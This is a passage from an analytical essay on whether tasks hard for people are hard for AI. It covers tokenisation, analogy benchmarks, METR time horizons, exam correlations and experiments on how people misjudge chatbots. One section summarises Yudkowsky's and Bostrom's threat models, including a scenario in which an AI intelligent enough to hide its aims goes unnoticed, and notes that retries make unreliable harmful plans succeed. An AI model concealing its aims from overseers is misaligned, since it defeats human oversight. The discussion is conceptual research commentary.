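The nearest established term for human-difficulty projection is "cognitive anthropomorphism", which is broader. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, uses it to mean expecting AI to have the same nature as human intelligence. This includes expectations about what will be difficult for a system, what kinds of mistakes it will make, and how it will tell images apart.

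### A missing ability or a quirk of format

Firestone's approach could make it impossible to show that a machine lacks an ability, because every success would count as evidence of ability and every failure would be blamed on the test. We therefore need to know when we can draw a general conclusion from a failure on an easy task.

How strongly a failure suggests that a machine lacks an ability depends partly on how likely the machine would be to fail if it had the ability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can reason by analogy, and that a model without this ability would fail a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability that the ability is missing from 50 to 95 per cent. But if the test is so awkward that a capable model would fail it 80 per cent of the time, a failure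 raises the probability only to 54 per cent.

Counting the letters in "strawberry" is an awkward test of almost anything except spelling. Before a language model processes a word, software called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. It might cut this word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network receives three numbers and no letters. The model can count the r's only if it has learned from other text that the first piece contains one and the last contains two. To check whether this is the problem, a person can type the word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own number. If the model then answers correctly, the format was the problem; if not, the model may be bad at counting, which Millière and Rathkopf say language models can't do reliably without a programming tool or carefully designed prompts.

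Neither result is much evidence of whether the model can do calculus. The mistake is better evidence that a model can guess without showing it. A person who couldn't see the letters would probably say so, but a chatbot may answer "two" with complete confidence.

A dispute over analogies is harder to settle. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins K, T, D, R, A, M, for example, and KTD changes to KTA, then TDR should change to TDM. The models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

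Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, so the models might have understood the analogy but lost count. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to count, but can look back at the alphabet in front of them.

Letting the model use a program to count can separate these explanations. If it then succeeds, counting was the obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell could still object that someone who truly grasps an analogy should be able to apply it to a new alphabet without help. The disagreement would then be about what "reasoning by analogy" includes, which no further test score will resolve. A user might not care much about that definition, because a model that needs a tool is reliable only when it has the tool.

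The best evidence that an ability is missing is a failure that persists after researchers have removed plausible obstacles. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised among people. Researchers taught him American Sign Language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure, it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

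In 2020, Firestone suggested that machines may have a real gap in their ability to judge whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape touched or enclosed another, but all nine did little better than guessing when they had to say whether two shapes were the same. This looks like a real gap because the tasks the networks could do used the same pictures and the same form of answer.

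Even so, it was risky to infer what such networks could never do. Some researchers thought the networks would need feedback connections, which send signals from later layers back to earlier ones, as the brain does. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues concluded from their experiments on visual reasoning that such connections might not be necessary. A persistent failure is therefore good evidence about the systems tested, but weaker evidence about systems with different training.

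### Small error rates in long tasks

Errors on easy steps can matter a lot even if they reveal nothing about a model's deeper abilities. Suppose a bookkeeping job has 100 simple steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it finishes without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For a second model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is about 90 per cent. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but only the second would usually complete the job correctly.

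A model can also get this benefit by fixing its mistakes instead of making fewer. If the first model caught and fixed nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand would stay wrong, and it would also finish about 90 per cent of the time.

Real errors are not independent, and the METR measurements that Mineault and colleagues used show models doing better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. Errors can also cluster in one kind of step. A model that is perfect at everything except counting letters might have the same 99 per cent average, but it would fail every job that involves counting letters and complete all the others. Knowing which steps go wrong is more useful than the average to someone deciding whether to use the model.

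### Whether childish errors hide danger

Some writers on AI risk think underrating machines has worse consequences than an unfair test result. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that people picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein, although the two have nearly identical brains. Anything below the village idiot looks stupid to them. An AI could therefore improve for years without worrying anyone, because it still couldn't hold a conversation, and then very quickly cross the small distance from the idiot to Einstein.

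In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes another way blunders could mislead people. He imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones hit civilians because their software misjudges the situation. Each software improvement reduces accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They then relax about a system intelligent enough to hide its aims, even though the conclusion no longer holds for such a system.

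Language models don't fit Yudkowsky's picture very well. They learned to converse while still making mistakes that a child wouldn't, so their progress can't be described as a single point moving up a scale. But uneven abilities can also support his conclusion, since a system could be dangerous in one field while looking silly in another.

One reason to resist this conclusion is that a harmful plan with many steps can fail at any of them, so a machine that makes silly mistakes may be too unreliable to carry it out. Retries weaken this protection, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a 100-step plan has a 37 per cent chance of success, three independent tries have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If an attack has only a 3 per cent chance, 100 independent tries raise that to about 95 per cent. Unreliability protects people mainly where a failed attempt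 is expensive or alerts somebody who can stop the next one.

Childish errors alone are therefore not a good reason to dismiss the danger a system might pose. Whether the system is dangerous depends on what it can do in the relevant field and what access it has.

### Whether human ability is general

Both charges assume that human abilities are a poor yardstick for machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, goes further and concludes that human intelligence isn't general at all. On this view, people are good mainly at what their ancestors needed to survive, and Moravec's paradox exposes an "illusion of our generality". People feel able to do anything because they can't perceive the abilities they lack, such as a bat's echolocation.

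The paper recommends that researchers replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence." This means a system that can learn to surpass people at anything important they do and can also do useful things they can't.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They hold that the brain, like a computer, is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

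People cannot learn most possible tasks, but no machine can either. Take just the rules that turn 20 yes-or-no answers into one more yes or no. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers, and a rule can assign yes or no to each of them. The number of different rules is therefore 2 multiplied by itself about a million times, which has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules are patternless lists that no learner could work out without seeing almost every entry. If failing to learn them makes people specialised, then any system that anyone could build is specialised too, including the one the paper recommends. The paper avoids this problem for its own proposal by requiring only competence at important tasks, and by that standard people are fairly general.

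The evolutionary part of the argument also doesn't easily explain why many people learn to do calculus or fly a helicopter well, since natural selection can't have prepared anyone for either. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can't adapt to such tasks "at a high level", citing as evidence that computers play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen. But they are judging a person by what is easy for a machine, which is human-difficulty projection in reverse.

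## Are tasks that are hard for people hard for machines?

Researchers can check how well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty by giving people and machines the same questions and comparing which ones each gets wrong. Most of these comparisons use exam questions or puzzles, and they usually show that machines fail somewhat more often on the questions that more people get wrong.

### Easy questions that models failed in 2024

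The best-known comparison, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024), tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The strongest was GPT-4, so the results describe an older generation of models. The questions covered addition with up to 100 digits, anagrams, the location and size of cities, science, and editing tasks such as putting a list in alphabetical order.

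To measure human difficulty, the researchers looked for features that make a question hard for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then surveyed people and converted these features into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, "ngiotuq" scored 50, and the 16-letter "elmtweoascnednkg" scored 97. The score reflects how hard people expect a question to be, so it may differ from the percentage who would actually fail.

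Every model got fewer answers right as the difficulty score rose, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60 per cent of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on easy science questions. The wording also mattered. A model might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

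These findings are compatible, because a model can fail more often on questions people find harder and still be unreliable on easy ones. If a model gets 90 per cent of hard questions and 10 per cent of easy ones wrong, human difficulty predicts its failures very well, but users still can't rely on its answers to easy questions. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that there is no "safe zone" where users can trust the models completely.

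According to the press release, the mismatch also persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out too late for the main study. The evidence for this is weaker because it consists of dozens of examples that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected in a separate document and call anecdotal. These examples show that the failures still happened, but not how often.

Short sums, at least, no longer seem to be a problem. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 20 sums each. Each sum had three numbers of up to three digits, and the models answered all 460 correctly.

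### Exam questions

Exams are useful for this comparison because examiners know how many students got each question wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5, about 4,200 questions from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, an American college admission test.

They treated the models as a class of students and estimated each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the formula they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). A model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73 per cent chance when its ability is one unit higher.

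They then compared this ranking of the questions with the students' ranking. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.13 for the medical questions, about 0.3 for both reading tests and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one of two questions is harder for students, it is also harder for the models about six times in ten, compared with five times in ten by chance.

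The figures are low partly because the models did so well on the exams. At least nine in ten models could answer 76 per cent of the medical questions, which leaves few failures to compare. If a model failed only the ten questions that students found hardest out of 1,000, its failures would follow human difficulty perfectly, but the correlation between the students' difficulty ranking and the model's right and wrong answers would be only 0.17. As models improve, a low correlation becomes weaker evidence that human difficulty doesn't matter.

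In the exams that Li and colleagues studied, questions that were hard for students but easy for models were common, and the reverse was very rare. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, between 22 and 70 per cent, depending on the exam, were solved by over 90 per cent of models. Of the easiest third, at most 1.3 per cent were answered wrongly by most models. This doesn't show that any one model is reliable on easy questions, since each could fail on different ones that most of the others solve.

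Models are also poor at predicting which questions students find hard. When Li and colleagues asked models to rate each question's difficulty for students, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those results. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

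Models may contain more information about what people find hard than they give when asked. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict a problem's difficulty from the activity inside a model. For problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for students. The comparison with Li and colleagues isn't exact, because the problems were different and the probes had learned from students' results. The correlation also doesn't show which problems the models get wrong, since a model could contain the information that a problem is hard for students and still solve it.

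*Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exam study, compared 13 models with students' results from almost 120,000 exam sittings. It used more than 7,000 questions with restricted access, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. On questions without images, the correlation between how hard questions were for students and how hard they were for models was 0.32 for the exam after the second year of medical school and 0.33 for the exam after the fifth.

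They also listed the questions that at most 30 per cent of students got right and those that at least two of the best models got wrong. In the second-year exam, 12 of the 128 questions on the students' list (9 per cent) were also on the models' list, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the other text questions. In the fifth-year exam, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. Questions that were very hard for students were thus two to four times as likely to be hard for the best models, but the models still handled most of them without trouble.

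How hard a problem is for people may be a weaker guide to how hard it is for a model when the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran the model GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics at low, medium and high reasoning settings. They trained a probe to predict how hard each problem would be for the model before it wrote anything. The predictions correlated with difficulty for students at about 0.65 on the low setting and about 0.45 on the high one.

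Lugoloobi and colleagues write that models represent human difficulty even when it "no longer predicts model failure". Their figures don't support a claim that strong. A correlation of 0.45 is still clearly positive, and it involves the probe's predictions, not the model's actual failures. As the model reasoned for longer, the correlation between predicted and actual success also fell from 0.58 to 0.40, so some of the apparent change may come from a less accurate probe.

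### Word puzzles, counting and marking

Word puzzles contain more items that nearly everyone gets right than exams do, since exams have few. In the New York Times game Spelling Bee, players list as many words as they can make from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested three model families, in 39 combinations of model and settings, on 58 of these puzzles, with results from 10,000 players for each puzzle.

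The share of players who missed a word again correlated modestly with the share of configurations that missed it (0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model). Long words were much harder for models than for people. Players found four-letter words 1.3 times as often as words of seven or more letters, while the smallest models found them over 70 times as often.

The models also had trouble with some common words. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, and 91 per cent of players found it, but the models missed it 94 per cent of the time. Fairly small Qwen3 models made up 30 of the 39 configurations, but they don't account for all the misses. The 39 configurations made 195 attempts across the five puzzles, and a 94 per cent miss rate leaves only 12 successes. The nine configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini made 45 of the attempts, so even if all 12 successes were theirs, they missed "data"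 at least 33 times.

None of the models' final lists contained a word with a forbidden letter, so they were good at checking letters and may have been able to recognise "data" as a valid answer. They either failed to think of the word or stopped too soon. The players may also have used the game's hints about the first letters and lengths of the remaining words.

Belotti and colleagues found an even larger gap between tasks. They tested models on eight tasks from economics experiments, where researchers use dull work to measure people's effort. The models averaged 100 per cent on addition and 98 per cent on finding two numbers that add up to ten, but 27 per cent on counting the zeros in a table of 150 ones and zeros and 25 per cent on a small Sudoku.

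The models' counting scores varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 17 of 20 tables right, or 85 per cent. The format may also have lowered the scores, because Belotti and colleagues gave the models screenshots and counted any answer over 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, as wrong. They describe counting as less demanding for people than addition, but they didn't test people on either. The study therefore shows that the models performed unevenly across tasks, but it doesn't establish that they did worse on the tasks people find easier.

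Marking schoolwork is the one task where researchers looked for a relation between human and machine difficulty and found none. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers. It measured human difficulty by how much human markers agreed with one another, and machine difficulty by how much the model agreed with the human markers. The estimated relation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions on which human markers agreed most were among those the models marked worst.

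This is surprising, since a model can hardly agree with human marks that are inconsistent. But all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions. In a simple statistical test on ten questions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to stand out clearly from chance. Agreement between markers is also an unusual measure of difficulty, because vague instructions can make two teachers disagree even if neither finds the marking hard.

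### The time a skilled person needs

METR, the evaluation group whose measurements Mineault and colleagues used, found the strongest relation between human and machine difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the group's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, they timed people with relevant skills and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The tasks took people from a few seconds to more than eight hours.

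They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a skilled person needs and k sets how steeply success falls. The number h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the work takes a person, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

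The logarithm of the time people took on a task accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in the models' average success between tasks, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.91. By the same rough guide as before, when two tasks are compared, the one that takes people longer is also harder for the models nearly nine times in ten.

This relation is much stronger than the ones from exams partly because the tasks vary so widely in length. An eight-hour task takes over ten thousand times as long as a two-second one, while most exam questions probably take between half a minute and several minutes. It's easy to predict that a model will do better at choosing the right file than at training a neural network, but harder to predict which of two questions on the same exam it will do better on. The average also covered models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which smooths out the quirks of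 individual systems.

The tasks were also a selected group. People and models could do all of them on a computer, and a program could score most of the results. Few depended on other people or on knowing an organisation's history. Kwa, West and colleagues rated how "messy" the tasks were, for instance whether a mistake was hard to undo, and found that models did worse on the messier ones than their length alone would predict.

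The human times also depend on who does the work. On some real problems in METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A model that can do a task that takes a contractor four hours may therefore save a maintainer less than an hour.

By 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and timing people on longer tasks is expensive, since ten attempts at a 40-hour task take ten working weeks of labour.

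In the written work that Mertens and colleagues tested, success was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On the example curve above, it would fall from 76 per cent at 19 minutes to 24 per cent at 190. Mistakes are more likely to ruin software than much office writing, which may explain some of the difference. Success may also fall more steeply within each occupation, with these trends partly cancelling out when researchers pool them.

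### Within one kind of task and across kinds

An invented example shows how longer tasks can be harder for a machine within every kind of task but easier overall. Suppose a machine attempts exam mathematics and housework with these results:

| Kind of task | Time a person needs | Machine's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exam mathematics | 10 minutes | 95% |
| Exam mathematics | 60 minutes | 80% |
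| Housework | 10 seconds | 50% |
| Housework | 60 seconds | 30% |

When a task takes people six times as long, the machine's success rate is 15 percentage points lower within mathematics and 20 points lower within housework. But the machine averages 87.5 per cent on the two longest tasks and 40 per cent on the two shortest. Across all four, the correlation between success and the logarithm of human time is +0.72, so longer tasks appear easier for the machine.

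Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the mathematics problems take longer than the chores and the machine is also much better at mathematics. METR's finding that success falls as tasks take people longer is therefore compatible with Moravec's observation that machines struggle with tasks people do in seconds.

The overall correlation also depends heavily on the task lengths in the sample. With the machine's abilities unchanged, the correlation drops from +0.72 to −0.23 when the sample also includes a ten-second sum that the machine gets right 99 per cent of the time and an hour of kitchen cleaning that it completes 2 per cent of the time.

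The German medical exams contain a real example of the reversal. Within the text questions, student difficulty and model difficulty had a positive correlation. But some of the exam questions also included an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph. The table compares these with the text questions students found hardest in the second-year exam:

| Second-year exam | Students | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
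|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest text questions for students | 22.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Questions with an image | 64.3% | 82.5% | 92.1% | 97.3% |

Students did almost three times as well on the image questions as on the hardest text questions. All three models did worse on the image questions, although for Gemini the difference was only about one percentage point. The same reversal appears in the fifth-year exam. Student scores would be a misleading guide to which of these two groups a model does worse on, even though they are a modest guide to model difficulty within the text questions.

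In the second-year exam, images raised the students' error rate only 1.2-fold, compared with 7-fold for Gemini and over 23-fold for Claude. Such ratios can exaggerate the effect of images, because the models made so few mistakes on text. Gemini's error rate rose from 0.4 to 2.7 per cent, a smaller increase in percentage points than the students'. But Claude's rose from 0.7 to 17.5 per cent, a large increase by either measure.

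METR found a similar difference between kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For mid-2025 models, horizons on tasks that involved looking at a screen and operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. Many of the human times were estimates, so the exact ratio is uncertain. With a 50-fold difference, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a two-minute horizon on screen tasks. A task that takes a person ten minutes would then be easy for the model if it involved software and hard if it involved operating a computer by looking at the screen.

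The correlation in Wang, Insulla and Montanari's puzzles reversed in the same way. This means that a machine's success on one-hour mathematics problems is a good reason to trust it with ten-minute ones, but a poor reason to trust it to put a plate in a cupboard.

The distinction is only useful if people define the kinds of task before they see the results. Otherwise, they can explain away a failure by putting the task in a separate kind. For example, adding numbers and counting zeros could both count as simple arithmetic, or the first could count as calculation and the second as vision. Even a narrow kind has exceptions, such as "data" among four-letter words. Obvious features, such as the subject or whether a question includes an image, are safer because researchers can record them in advance.

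### What researchers have not yet measured

None of these studies compares people and machines on a sample of both mental and physical tasks. Most of the data on individual questions come from exams and puzzles, and so do the school-mathematics questions that Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux used in experiments on what people expect of AI. METR's main measurements cover computer work. The studies therefore provide little evidence about seeing, walking and handling objects, the skills that made the paradox famous.

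The usual measure of human difficulty, the share of people who fail, would also not work well for those skills. Almost every healthy adult can pour a glass of water, pick up a coin and climb a stair, so we can't use failure rates to predict which should be hardest for a robot. The time people take to do each task would separate them better.

A better test would choose several kinds of task in advance and cover the same range of human completion times in each. For instance, researchers could choose tasks that take people ten seconds, one minute, ten minutes and an hour from mathematics, software, office work and housework. With 25 tasks for each combination, the test would have 400. Researchers could then estimate how much harder longer tasks are for machines within each kind, and how much difficulty differs between kinds at the same length. Housework would probably account for most of the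 expense, because someone would have to reset the room after every attempt.

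## How the public and experts misjudge machines

How hard a task is for people is at best a modest guide to how hard it is for machines, so anyone who relies on it heavily should misjudge machines in predictable places. Critics who think people overrate machines and critics who think people underrate them both say that people judge machines this way, but much of their evidence consists of examples such as chess and "strawberry". Two Harvard economists, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, tested the claim with experiments.

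### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for pupils from about age nine to the end of high school. They gave the problems to adults recruited online, collecting about 40 answers per problem on average, and measured a problem's human difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

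ChatGPT got 82 per cent of the problems right and the adults 67 per cent. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of those that nearly everyone solved and about a fifth of those that most people got wrong. This is unusual, since Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse as questions became harder for people. The result may apply only to this old model and these questions. But it allows a clean test, because using human difficulty to predict this model's answers did not make the predictions more accurate.

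Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would perform and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen test-taker would. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the test-taker had got each one right. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

Participants expected ChatGPT to succeed about 90 per cent of the time on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. Its actual success rate was close to 82 per cent at every level of difficulty, so they overrated it by about 8 points on the easiest problems and underrated it by about 17 on the hardest. Their average prediction was 80 per cent, which is almost exactly right, so a poll that asked only how good ChatGPT was at school mathematics would have found the public's judgment very accurate.

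Predictions about people fell twice as steeply as predictions about ChatGPT, from about 85 to 30 per cent. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that participants may have treated ChatGPT like a person who is very good at mathematics, which would explain the difference without assuming that they projected human difficulty onto it only halfway. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-taker lowered their predictions by 3.5 points for every ten-point increase in the share of people who fail, close to the 3.2 points among participants judging ChatGPT.

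The procedure may have strengthened the effect, because participants had just struggled with the problems themselves and had their difficulty fresh in mind. Someone who pastes a tax question into a chatbot without trying to answer it may have only a vague idea of how hard it is.

### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

A single success or failure also changes what people expect next, and how much it should change depends on the task. Suppose an employer thinks a new bookkeeper is equally likely to be strong or weak. The following numbers are invented:

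| What the bookkeeper does | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy task | 95% | 60% | strong, 1.6 to 1 |
| Fails an easy task | 5% | 40% | weak, 8 to 1 |
| Passes a hard task | 50% | 10% | strong, 5 to 1 |
| Fails a hard task | 50% | 90% | weak, 1.8 to 1 |

If the bookkeeper fails one easy task, the employer should think there is an 89 per cent chance that the bookkeeper is weak. If the failed task was hard, the chance is only 64 per cent, because strong bookkeepers often fail hard tasks too. Before any failure, the employer expects the bookkeeper to have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at the next hard task. That estimate drops to 14 per cent after the bookkeeper fails an easy task, but only to 24 per cent after a hard one.

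Judging people's ability by the hardest tasks they can do is sound, because those who can do the hard tasks in a subject can nearly always do the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this reasoning the "Ability Model", and examiners assume the same when they estimate a pupil's ability from a test.

Now suppose that a strong AI system passes 90 per cent of tasks and a weak one passes 60 per cent, however hard people find them. The weak system fails four times as often, so any failure favours "weak" by 4 to 1. Somebody using the bookkeeper's table would put the odds at 8 to 1 after a failure on an easy task and 1.8 to 1 after a failure on a hard one, overreacting to the first and underreacting to the second. They would also overreact to a success on a hard task, because the table gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of "strong" when any success favours it by only 1.5 to 1.

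To see whether people reason like this about AI, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict ChatGPT's success on one of the hardest problems. They then showed participants ChatGPT's real answer, right or wrong, to another problem that was either easy or hard, and asked for a second prediction. The estimates imply that a correct answer raised predictions by about 13 points more when the problem was one most people fail than when it was easy. A wrong answer lowered predictions by only about 5 points more when the problem was easy than when it was hard.

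Both differences are consistent with projection, but the one for failures is small. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that some participants also reasoned directly from one problem to a similar one, so a failure on a hard problem would have seemed especially relevant to the hard problem they had to predict. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that successes on hard problems impress people than that mistakes on easy ones put them off. Being impressed probably also made their predictions more accurate, because they had initially underrated ChatGPT on hard problems.

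### Dividing work between people and a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto AI never settles on dividing tasks between AI and her staff, even where that would be the most profitable arrangement. If she sees an AI beat her staff at hard problems, she concludes that it has more ability than they do and must be better at the easy problems too, so she hands over everything. If it does worse than her staff at whatever she has given it, she takes everything back. She can also stay with an all-human workforce indefinitely, because she then never sees evidence that could change her mind.

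They tested this with two sets of the TIMSS problems. People solved 78 per cent of the easy set and 23 per cent of the hard set, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then made a final choice covering ten problems of each type. Half the participants used an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers. The other half used a plain "black box", described without reference to humans.

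With the humanlike Morgan, 34 per cent of participants gave the AI both the easy and the hard problems, compared with 15 per cent with the black box. The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems, which 55 per cent did with Morgan and 73 per cent did with the black box. A humanlike appearance therefore seems to make people more likely to assume that what is hard for people is also hard for a machine.

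In this experiment, the best division of labour solves 14.4 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 when the AI does everything and 10.1 when people do. Handing over too much meant about one fewer problem solved, while refusing the AI altogether would have meant over four fewer.

Participants also had a hard time learning the right answer from experience. If someone tried the AI and a person on 15 easy problems each, the true gap of 12 points would be smaller than the typical variation due to chance, and the AI would look at least as good as the person about one time in four. Some people who gave everything to the AI may therefore have drawn a reasonable conclusion from misleading results. Chance doesn't explain the difference between Morgan and the black box, since it should affect both groups equally.

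The small sample is a bigger worry. These percentages come from 117 people, whom Dreyfuss and Raux recruited after a first round with 309. In the first round, the black box also reduced full adoption, but it didn't make people more likely to choose the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so in the second round they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". This is a plausible fix, but they made it after seeing the first results, and someone else should repeat the experiment with a larger sample. The black box also lowered people's general confidence in the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for that.

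### A chatbot for parents

The third experiment concerned parenting advice rather than school mathematics. ParentData.org, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster, has a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey searches a set of questions whose answers people have checked, and displays the answer to the one that best matches the user's question. When it makes a mistake, it therefore usually gives a good answer to a different question.

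Some of these mistakes look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a distracted person could make the first mistake, while hardly anyone would make the second.

Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations with equally useless answers, according to parents' ratings, but in each pair parents had rated one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two failures, which were the reasonable kind for about half of the parents and the unreasonable kind for the rest.

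Confidence in the chatbot dropped in both groups, but the drop was 80 per cent larger among parents who saw unreasonable failures. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49 per cent of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39 per cent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the second (about 6) used it. Because so few people did, the difference in link choices is much firmer evidence.

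Dreyfuss and Raux interpret this as projection of similarity instead of difficulty, with the parents expecting the machine to confuse the things a person would confuse. One could still defend the parents' reaction, because the baby-food answer suggests that the chatbot matches words without following the question, and a cautious parent might reasonably worry about what else it will mix up. The two groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them formed the wrong impression of it, but nobody in either group had the information to know that.

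In an interview for Zaino's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that companies might train chatbots to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, instead of just maximising the quality of their answers. That would keep more people using a good chatbot, but it would also make a bad one harder to recognise, because childish errors are the ones users can spot without knowing the subject.

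### When projection is a reasonable guess

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. They write a task's perceived difficulty for AI as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true machine difficulty.

If 80 per cent of people fail a task and a machine fails it 20 per cent of the time, a person who gives the human failure rate a weight λ of one half would expect the machine to fail 50 per cent of the time. The weight is larger when the person's own information about the machine is less reliable. Someone who knows nothing about the machine would set λ near 1, and someone who has watched it for months would set it lower.

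Judging AI by what people find hard can be rational when human difficulty is a decent starting guess, as the exam studies suggest it often is within a single subject. The habit does more harm when people generalize from one kind of task to another, for example from contract law to reading a chart.

### How far one answer carries

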